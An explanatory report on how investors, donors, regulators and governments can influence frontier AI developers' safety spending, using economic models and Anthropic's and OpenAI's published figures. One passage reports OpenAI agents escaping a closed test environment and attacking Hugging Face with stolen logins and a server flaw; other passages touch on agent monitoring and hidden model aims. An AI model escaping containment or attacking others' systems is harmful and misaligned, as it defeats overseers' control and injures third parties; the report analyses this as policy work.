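# How much control funders and governments have over AI developers' safety spending

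## What is a safety budget, and who outside the company might control it?

A safety budget is the money, staff time and computing power that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer devotes to preventing harm from its own models. The term matters most for the few frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks the industry, covers five of the largest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

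Each of these companies decides how much to spend on safety, and outsiders often cannot see the figure. Anthropic gave no total for its safety research in the draft prospectus for its public share offering, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Investors, donors, regulators and governments may still be able to raise or lower that spending. An outsider's leverage is how far it can move the spending from what the company would otherwise have chosen.

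### What a developer does with its chips

Computing power ("compute") comes from data centres full of specialised chips. It made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

A developer uses its chips mainly to serve customers, do capability research and do safety research. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer their questions or write their code. Capability research is work intended to make models more capable. Safety research includes, for instance, running a model through thousands of staged situations to see whether it lies or breaks rules. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers and half to research and development of all kinds.

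Capability research includes much more than training the next model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, generating artificial training data and basic research. An outsider who tracked only the final runs would have seen about a tenth of the spending on research compute.

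All these uses draw on mostly the same chips, which are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a May 2026 finding that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Developers must book much of their capacity years ahead, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, so a safety team that needs more chips this month will usually get them only if another team gives them up. The same article reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

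### What the safety budget contains

A safety budget consists of compute, money and researchers, and it is hard to substitute one for another. A company with billions in the bank may be unable to hire enough people who know how to test a model for deception. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that goes to safety, but it cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A developer that moved ten experienced safety researchers to product work would cut its safety budget badly, even if its compute allocation stayed the same. The usual spending categories don't show safety separately. Epoch AI, for example, sorts developers' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder.

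Five kinds of work usually belong in the budget:

- Alignment research tries to make a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic counts it as safety work, along with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).
- Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could, say, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.
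- Monitoring means checking what models do once they are running, including inside the company. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were at work simultaneously on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software checked each action beforehand and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, as Business Today reports.
- Security keeps thieves away from models and research secrets, and guards against sabotage by staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that rules written about models alone would miss this work entirely, since a stolen algorithm is not a property of any model.
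- Misuse prevention covers the filters that block harmful requests and the vetting of customers who want the riskier tools.

Published figures may not cover all five. Anthropic's percentage is a share of research compute, so it presumably leaves out the chips used to screen customers' requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts those screening systems in a separate category from research. Two companies doing identical work could therefore publish quite different numbers, depending on what they count.

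### Where safety work shades into capability research

Training a model to follow instructions shows how unclear the boundary between safety and capability spending is. After its first stage of training, a model has learned to continue text. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. The model learns to do what the user asked and to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. It also becomes a product that people will pay for. Because the same training run improves both safety and capability, there is no obvious way to divide its cost between them.

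This training is part of a stage called post-training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan, citing industry observers, put at 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute in 2025. Much of that stage has little to do with safety, but a developer under pressure to show a bigger safety budget could relabel some of it as safety spending and report a rise without doing anything new.

Larsen and Dean would close the gap with a strict rule: work that improves capabilities at all counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean towards a strict definition. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than let capability work slip through. But partly because companies need some compute left over to improve safety, they stop short of the simplest definition,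 which would count everything a developer does as capability work. If the law limited capability work, a strict definition would give developers a reason to drop any safety project that also made the model better.

### The outsiders

Shareholders own the company and normally elect its directors, although Anthropic's seven founders are to control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, according to Reuters. Lenders can attach conditions to a loan or refuse to lend again. Computing suppliers matter because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Donors give money for a stated purpose, either to a developer with a charitable arm or to researchers elsewhere. Foundations do the same on a larger scale and more permanently, and may also hold shares in a developer or appoint its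 directors. Regulators write and enforce rules.

States can also own AI developers or be their customers. A state that owned a developer could set its budget outright, while a customer has to bargain and may push for fewer safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that the US Department of War has been in dispute with Anthropic over the company's unwillingness to let the department use its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

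### Three forms of control, tried on one developer

An outsider can set spending totals, approve or block particular projects, or change what is profitable and leave the decision to the company. The choice of method affects the result. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and, without outside intervention, gives 50 to customers, 45 to capability research and 5 to safety. Each unit is worth $1 million a year to the company wherever it is used.

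| What the outsider does | Customers | Capability research | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Requires 10 units for safety; developer does new work | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Requires 10 units for safety; developer relabels | 50 | 45 | 5 (reported as 10) |
| Caps capability research at 30 units | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| Holds up a training run until extra tests are done | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Blocks the run for good | 50 | 45 | 5 |
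| Sets a $40 million fine for a serious accident | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Sets a $20 million fine for a serious accident | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The two rows that require 10 units show a spending floor, which is one way to set a total. If the developer relabels 5 units of instruction training as safety spending, the rule has no additionality, meaning it causes no new safety spending. A floor could even reduce spending if the developer had planned to spend 12 units and found that 10 satisfied the law.

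A total can instead cap capability research, and the effect on safety then depends on where the freed chips go. In the table, they all go to customers. Larsen and Dean model a cap of 15 percent on capability work. They also publish an invented example with a milder limit, in which capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. Customers get most of the freed chips, and their share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Safety also gains, with research that has no capability benefits and systems that screen for misuse each rising from 4 to 11 percent.

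A project veto applies to one decision at a time. Suppose 20 of the 45 research units are meant for a single training run, and a regulator holds it up until the developer has tested for dangerous capabilities. The developer takes 2 units from its other research, does the tests and gets approval. If the regulator refuses instead, the developer moves the 20 units to other capability projects and the safety budget doesn't change. The public may still be safer because the dangerous run never happened, so the safety budget is a poor measure of what a veto achieves. Anthropic has called for governments to have a way to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings the rules into force.

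The fines in the last two rows are an example of steering by incentives. Suppose a developer estimates its chance of a serious accident at 15 percent a year and believes 3 more units of safety work would cut it to 5 percent. With a $40 million fine, the extra work saves the developer an expected $4 million (a tenth of the fine) and costs $3 million, so it goes ahead. With a $20 million fine, the expected saving is only $2 million, so it does no extra work. The regulator cannot see the developer's estimates, and they may be wrong. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and their co-authors at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours this approach if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. It recommends giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

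### Why outsiders want control, and why developers resist

The people who bear the harm are often not the people who set the budget. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containing those agents. A developer setting its budget will count the damage to its own reputation and possible claims against it, but it has little commercial reason to count strangers' losses that it will never have to pay for. Those losses could be enormous. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

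Developers have good reasons to resist outside control. They know more than anyone else about their models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to keep relying on them for that knowledge even under strong regulation. But the same knowledge makes it easy for developers to relabel other spending as safety spending. Outside control is also difficult because AI changes quickly. A California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released its o1 models, which gain much of their ability from longer "thinking" when used. The small version almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

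Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, it may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to competitors. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies made a similar point about the pressure not to slow down alone in a signed statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This pressure is a strong objection to outside control of a single company, but a much weaker one to a rule that binds all of them, and it may even be a reason to adopt such a rule. The companies would struggle to write that rule themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down raises serious problems under US antitrust law, as Holland & Knight explain.

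## What gives an outsider leverage over how a company spends?

An outsider can get a developer that fears losing ground to competitors to spend more on safety only by offering something it wants or making a threat it takes seriously. The outsider also needs a way to check what the developer did afterwards. Economists developed much of the relevant theory between 1974 and 1998 while studying central planning, teachers' pay, company hierarchies and foreign aid. None of it was about AI, so applying it to safety budgets takes some judgement.

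### The most a funder can demand

Suppose an investor offers a developer $10 billion on condition that the developer spends more on safety than it would like. If raising the money elsewhere would cost the developer an extra $0.5 billion, it will refuse any demand that costs it more than that. The investor's bargaining power is therefore worth only a twentieth of the money it offers. The better the developer's outside option, meaning what it can get by refusing, the less anyone can demand.

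The $0.5 billion is a limit on the demand's net cost to the developer. If the investor asks for $0.8 billion of extra safety work and the developer expects $0.4 billion of benefit from it (from fewer accidents, say), the net cost is $0.4 billion, which is under the limit, so the developer should agree.

Other demands count against the same limit. Aghion and Tirole's (1997) model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* has a similar constraint: a subordinate must end up at least as well off with his boss as he would be elsewhere. A boss who gives up control of something the subordinate cares about can pay him less, or take control of some other decision. Likewise, an investor can demand the full $0.5 billion of unwanted safety work if it doesn't ask for a board seat, but only $0.3 billion if it does, because the seat would cost the developer $0.2 billion in lost freedom.

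Most investors will get less than the maximum because they would also lose money by walking away. If this investor expects to earn $0.3 billion more from the developer than from its next-best investment, the developer may doubt that it would leave over safety. Investors acting together could demand far more, because refusing a condition set by every large investor might cost the developer $4 billion instead of $0.5 billion. An investor that hands over all the money on the first day loses this leverage because it has nothing left to withhold.

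### When earmarked money adds nothing

A donor can have the opposite problem, where the developer readily accepts a condition because it costs nothing. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on safety, and a donor gives it $20 million that it may spend only on safety. The developer cuts its own contribution to $80 million and spends the other $20 million on something else. Its accounts truthfully show that the donor's money went to safety, but total safety spending is still $100 million. This is an example of fungibility, in which money given for one purpose frees other money for another. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1998) describes the same problem in foreign aid. If a donor pays for a project that the government would have carried out anyway, the aid in effect pays for whatever the government does with the money it saved.

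An earmark binds when it forces the recipient to do something it would not have done with unrestricted money. A grant earmarked for safety requires the developer to spend at least the amount of the grant on safety. This binds only if the grant is larger than the total the developer would have spent on safety had the same money come without conditions. Otherwise, the developer can meet the requirement without changing its spending.

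Suppose the developer already spends $100 million on safety and would put 5 cents of every extra dollar into it. A $20 million grant would raise its safety spending to $101 million, whether or not the grant was earmarked for safety. The earmark makes no difference until the grant passes about $105 million. It does matter for a $150 million grant, because the developer would spend only $107.5 million on safety if the money were unrestricted. But the earmarked grant still raises safety spending by only $50 million, a third of its value.

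*A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) tested how often governments do this, using yearly figures from 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. It compared cheap loans for a particular sector with the government's spending on that sector. In the table, a diverted share of 0 means the whole loan became extra spending on the sector, and a share of 1 means the government treated the loan like any other income. The standard error shows roughly how far off the estimate could be by chance.

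| Sector | Change in sector spending per extra $1 lent | Share diverted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | +$0.92 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Energy | +$0.36 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Agriculture | −$0.05 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Education | +$1.55 | −0.60 | 1.58 |
| Health | −$0.31 | 1.33 | 1.18 |

Governments diverted most of the aid for energy and apparently all of the aid for farming, but little or none of the aid for transport. The education and health estimates are too imprecise to use. The paper lists education among the fungible sectors, based on a second method applied to public investment figures, but that conclusion looks weak because the same method gave an impossible share of −2.99 when applied to central government spending. The data did not support the common fear that governments were diverting aid to their armies.

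Outside money can also replace other revenue instead of adding to total spending. An extra dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents in the 14-country sample, but by only 33 cents in a larger sample of 38 countries. Feyzioglu and colleagues attribute the other 67 cents to lower taxes. A company that receives outside money could similarly raise less from investors.

These figures may also be off because some aid never enters the government's accounts, for example when a donor pays foreign experts directly. A researcher who counts that aid but cannot see the matching spending will wrongly conclude that the government diverted it. *Is foreign aid fungible?*, a study of education and health aid, finds that counting aid inside and outside the budget together biases the estimates.

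A donor can try to make an earmarked grant increase total spending on its purpose by requiring the recipient to maintain its own spending there and add the grant on top. To do that, the donor has to know what the recipient would have spent without the grant. Last year's budget is a poor guide when income varies from year to year, and the estimate is even harder to make when several donors don't coordinate. It would be especially hard for a fast-growing AI developer. If the developer spent $100 million on safety last year and plans to spend $200 million this year, a donor that gives $20 million and requires a total of $120 million is asking for $80 million less than the developer already planned to spend.

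Transport loans may have worked better because they often required the government to put in its own money, or because it is hard to build a smaller version of a large project. Feyzioglu and colleagues call the explanation uncertain. They advise donors to tie aid to the recipient's whole spending programme. A safety donor following that advice would have to negotiate over the entire safety budget, which few developers would agree to for $20 million.

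### A veto without knowledge

A regulator's right to block a project may give it little control in practice, even though it seems much more powerful than a donor. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows much less than her subordinate can always overrule him, but she risks picking something worse. She therefore approves what he proposes, which gives him the real authority.

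In their model, several possible projects look alike until somebody investigates them. The boss finds out which is best for her with probability E, and the subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability e. Her best project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If she knows the answer, she picks her own project. If only he knows, she approves his. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect:

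E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Suppose the boss is a regulator and the subordinate is a developer, with B equal to 100 and α equal to 0.6. If the regulator understands one decision in ten and the developer understands nine in ten, the regulator can expect 10 from its own choices and 48.6 from the developer's, or 58.6 in total. It makes the choice itself 10 percent of the time and rubber-stamps the developer's proposal 81 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, neither side knows enough to go ahead.

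Hiring experts may not help the regulator much. If it comes to understand two decisions in ten, its expected result rises to 63.2. But a developer that expects to be overruled more often has less reason to search for good projects. If e falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the regulator's expected result drops to 58.4, slightly worse than before it hired anybody.

The developer may also keep quiet about what it knows. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of finding its favourite project, which is worth $100 million to it, while the regulator's favourite would be worth only $30 million to the developer. In the model, the developer then stays silent because helping the regulator become better informed would be against its own interests. Overload and urgency weaken the regulator further, just as a boss with many subordinates investigates each one less and takes only a quick look at a product that will soon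 be obsolete.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, interference reduces initiative. They contrast this with cases such as tax inspection, where everyone knows in advance what counts as cheating and more checking always improves behaviour. Checking whether a developer spent what it promised is closer to tax inspection. The model better fits a regulator deciding which experiments the developer should run, since that interference reduces the developer's initiative.

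An uninformed regulator can still benefit from a veto if it demands proof. A boss who can't judge proposals will rubber-stamp them only if an average proposal is better than no project at all. Suppose four proposals in five are worth 25 to the public and the fifth does 50 in damage. The average is 10, so a regulator that cannot tell them apart approves them all. If it instead refuses every proposal until the developer proves it isn't the harmful kind, the average rises to 20, counting refused proposals as zero. Aghion and Tirole note that this requires hard evidence, which the regulator can easily verify. Records of a security test might qualify, but a developer's assurance that its model has no hidden aims would not. Demanding proof also addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid looking for danger, since a developer that hasn't looked can't provide the proof.

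### Paying for the part that can be counted

An outsider could instead reward results and leave the methods to the developer, but only some safety work produces results that anyone can count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with an American debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the test answers to improve her own performance rating.

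Suppose a safety team does 10 units of work without any bonus, 5 on dangerous-capability tests and 5 on searching for unknown ways the model might fail. An outsider can count only the tests. Both kinds of work are essential, so treat their combined value as the product of the two amounts, which is 25. A bonus for each test leads the team to do 9 units of testing and 2 of searching. The team now does 11 units of work instead of 10, but the value falls to 18.

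Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how large the bonus should be. When the measurement is exact, their formula comes down to:

best bonus = value of one more unit of testing − (value of one more unit of searching × k)

Here k is how much searching the team gives up for each extra unit of testing. If testing is worth 10, searching is worth 8 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If k is 1.5, the answer is −2, so the outsider should pay no bonus. If better tests make searching easier, k is negative. When k is −0.5, the best bonus is 14, which is more than the testing itself is worth.

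They also prove that if the uncounted task is essential and people can move effort freely between tasks, any bonus for the counted task pulls all the effort into it, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. The proof assumes that people will do some of the uncounted work without a reward. That seems plausible for safety researchers who care about the problem, but less so for a company under pressure to ship a product.

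Fast-food chains fit the pattern, although Holmstrom and Milgrom offer them as an illustration, not a test. Franchisees, who have a stake in the long-term value of their restaurants, pay at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and keep the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no performance pay, perhaps because a bonus for this month's sales would tempt them to neglect everything else.

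An outsider has two other ways to encourage work that nobody can measure. One is to restrict whatever competes with it. A limit on capability research makes safety work relatively more attractive without anyone having to measure it, although the developer may use the freed chips to serve customers instead. The outsider could also separate the jobs by paying one team for each test and giving a different team a fixed budget for open-ended searching, provided the developer couldn't move people between them.

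### Fixing an amount or setting a price

Even an outsider that can measure safety work has to choose between ordering a fixed amount and setting a price, such as a payment for each unit. If it knew the developer's costs fully, it could get the same result either way. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which does better when the outsider has to guess those costs.

Suppose a regulator wants about 10 units of safety work. At that level, it expects one more unit to cost the developer $5 million and to be worth $5 million to the public. The true cost is equally likely to be $7 million or $3 million, and it rises by $1 million with each further unit. The regulator can order exactly 10 units or pay the developer $5 million a unit. If it pays, the developer stops when the next unit would cost more than $5 million, so it does 8 units when costs are high and 12 when they are low.

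If each extra unit of safety work is worth $0.5 million less than the one before, the ideal amount when costs are high is about 8.7 units. Paying for the work produces 8 units and ordering it produces 10, so paying comes closer, and it does better by $1 million on average. If each extra unit is worth $3 million less than the one before, the ideal amount rises to 9.5 units. Ordering then comes closer, and it does better by $4 million on average.

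The general rule takes only a few steps. Let c be how fast the cost of one more unit rises and b how fast its value falls. Let θ be the surprise in cost, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Compared with a fixed order, a price changes the amount of work by −θ/c. This saves θ²/c, because the developer does less when work is unexpectedly expensive and more when it is cheap. But it moves the amount away from 10 units, where cost and value were expected to balance, and that loses (b + c)θ²/2c². Subtracting the loss from the saving and taking the average gives the advantage of a price over a fixed amount:

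σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

A fixed amount therefore works better than a price whenever b is larger than c, meaning that the value of extra work falls faster than its cost rises. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it is better to order the number needed than to set a price for flights and see how many are offered.

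Some safety work has to reach a threshold to be useful. A test environment that is slightly too weak to hold an AI agent may fail completely, but once it is strong enough, strengthening it further adds little. A fixed requirement suits this kind of work. The benefit of adding researchers to open-ended alignment research may fall more slowly, since the hundredth could contribute nearly as much as the ninetieth, so a payment would suit it better. Nobody has measured how the benefit changes with spending for either kind of work.

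Weitzman also shows that uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the choice unless the benefits are linked to the costs. In AI they may well be linked, because a stranger and more capable model could be both harder and more important to test. A payment would then lead the developer to cut back just when the work matters most. If each unit in the slow case is worth $1 million more than expected when its cost is high and $1 million less when its cost is low, the payment's $1 million advantage becomes a $1 million disadvantage.

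Prices have an advantage when many producers have different costs, because those with lower costs do more of the work. That advantage is probably small with only a handful of frontier developers using similar methods. Weitzman's comparison also doesn't fit safety budgets exactly, because it is between prices and fixed amounts of a product, such as clean air, whereas a safety budget is an input. If a test costs $7 million instead of $5 million, a developer required to spend $50 million on testing can run 7 tests instead of 10. A spending floor also gives developers a reason to relabel other spending as safety spending, which a requirement to pass a particular test would avoid.

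### What leverage depends on

The theory points to six things that determine how far an outsider can move a developer's safety budget:

- The developer's outside options. When investors are competing to put money in, each of them can demand very little. A developer that can pay for its own growth hardly needs to listen to any of them.
- How visible the spending is. A donor that cannot see the total has no way to tell an extra $20 million from a displaced $20 million.
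- Whether the threat is credible. The $40 million fine in the earlier example stops working if the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the regulator will ever collect. The expected saving falls from $4 million to $1 million, which is less than the extra safety work costs. Threats are least credible when carrying them out would hurt the outsider too, as when an investor would wreck the value of its own shares.
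- The outsider's own knowledge. Accounts show how much a developer spent, but it takes expertise to judge whether the work was any good or whether a proposed project is dangerous.
- Rivals outside the outsider's reach. Suppose extra testing delays a release by a month, which costs the developer $500 million if its competitors go ahead and $100 million if they have to wait as well. A $200 million penalty will get the testing done only if the rule covers the competitors.
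- Whether the outsider wants more safety at all. An investor with $0.5 billion of bargaining power can use it to demand faster releases and a smaller safety team. A government customer can do much the same with its contracts, as the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows.

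## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and what has changed the amount?

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering. The accounts give a good idea of how much the company spends on chips and how much of that spending serves paying customers, but a far less clear idea of how much it spends on safety.

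Anthropic's main costs are running its Claude models for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Safety research is presumably part of research and development. The company runs its chips as one pool and plans their use "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The economist Gan (2026) quotes that line from the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

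### Who uses Anthropic's chips

Tom's Hardware worked out the following split from the filing. The percentages are shares of each period's compute bill.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
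| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the bill in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. For 2025 as a whole, Gan puts the remainder at 62 percent or more. The 73 percent includes free use of Claude and use by Anthropic's own staff to write code, so it does not measure spending on research, let alone safety research. Without the free users, it could be as low as 66 percent.

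The accounts do show how expensive it is for Anthropic to use chips for safety. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and it had more demand than it could meet. Gan infers that Anthropic holds chips back from customers because the chips are worth even more to it in research, partly as a way to stay ahead of rivals. The $7 is an average, and the next customer might bring in less. Still, an outsider who asks Anthropic for another dollar of safety compute is asking it to give up something it values at well over a dollar.

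Gan's model also compares two ways a regulator could free up chips for safety. It could take them from customers, who would lose some service now, or from capability research, which would delay better models for everyone. The delay is smaller when research has a larger share of the chips. Taking one percentage point of compute from research delays the final, most capable model by 0.11 months if research has half the chips, and by 0.09 months if it has 65 percent. Under Gan's main assumptions, taking chips from research does less harm than taking them from customers once research has more than 64 percent. Gan concludes that Anthropic, where research has 73 percent, should slow capability research instead of rationing customers further.

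That conclusion is fragile. Gan acknowledges that the true research share may be below 64 percent, because free users and internal use inflate the figure of 73. The conclusion also depends on how quickly customers' benefit from extra service diminishes, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

### The 6 percent estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of statistics that developers could publish, including how they divide their compute. Anthropic has published one direct estimate of its own safety compute, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports as about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

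If that week was typical of the first half of the year, and the whole $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use counts as research and development, then safety work received about $360 million in six months, or 4 percent of the total compute bill. Neither assumption is reliable, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

A single week is a poor sample because safety work can come in bursts. A developer might use 18 percent of its research compute for safety in the week it tests a new model and 2 percent in each of the next three weeks. Its average would be 6 percent, but a one-week sample would show either 18 or 2. According to Gan, Anthropic also relied on best-effort labels to decide which jobs counted as safety. Business Today reports that the company calls its estimate conservative, so the true share may be higher.

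The figure is also out of date. The sample ended the day before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and both companies changed their safety work afterwards.

News coverage has added to the confusion. Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, for research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. Business Today, Mint and The Indian Express all took this to be safety's share of the compute used for that research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead took it to be the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work, which would make it unrelated to safety. The first reading is more common, but that is weak evidence for it because all four outlets were describing the same post. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, then described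 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" as going to safety monitoring. That changed the figure from a share of research compute to a share of all compute, and from safety work in general to one part of it.

Other figures of a few percent may be assumptions rather than measurements. Gan's model starts with 5 percent of compute in safety research, which Gan assumed in order to have a starting point for the calculation.

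Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't show safety separately. Even if both companies published the share of research compute they spend on safety, the percentages could mislead, because research's share of total compute spending can change. Research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan collects. If safety had received 6 percent of research compute in both years, that would have been about 4.5 percent of total compute spending in 2024 and about 3 percent in 2025.

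### What an auditor would need to see

Gan proposes that an auditor check how a developer divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, and whether the safety work also makes models more capable. The first check requires a record of every large computing job over many months, including the hours when chips sat idle. Cloud companies could confirm part of this record, since they can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they would find it much harder to tell a safety experiment from a capability experiment.

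For that, the auditor would need a definition of safety work that the developer could not change afterwards, and enough access to inspect a sample of the jobs. Staff records matter too, because chips are only part of the budget. Even perfect accounts would show only what the developer spent. To learn whether the spending made anyone safer, Gan would also measure how much particular safety work reduces the assessed risk.

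Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor statistics such as the compute split, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Their monitoring could greatly improve on the July estimate if they can examine the labels as well as the totals. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is less useful for this purpose. Its independent auditors are to assess the companies' internal controls, and Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

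### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI's best-known promise about safety spending shows why the definition matters. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, one of whom said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent at first and the bulk in the final year.

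The pledge was also tied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI's compute doubled each year after the first. The team's share of all the company's compute would then have been:

| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
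| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 2% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.75% |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team 2 percent of its compute in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the first year was over. All of Kahn's sources said the team had never received close to 20 percent of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

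Kahn's sources were anonymous and gave no figure for what the team received. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Together, these accounts are good evidence that the team was short of chips, but they can't establish exactly how far OpenAI fell below its promise, because the promise had no agreed meaning.

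The cause of the shortage seems to be internal. Five sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If so, the boardroom fight may have worsened a shortage that would have occurred anyway.

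Outsiders had little chance to intervene. Kahn's account mentions no investor, donor or regulator with the right to enforce what OpenAI had publicly announced. Former employees could have warned the public, but under OpenAI's exit agreements they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pause

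In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. The models used stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

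A second warning came on 7 August, during internal tests of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Its results were so strong that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at that level could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without help.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Staff used the time to strengthen the company's research systems and try attacking them. When OpenAI announced the pause in August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Smaller training jobs continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

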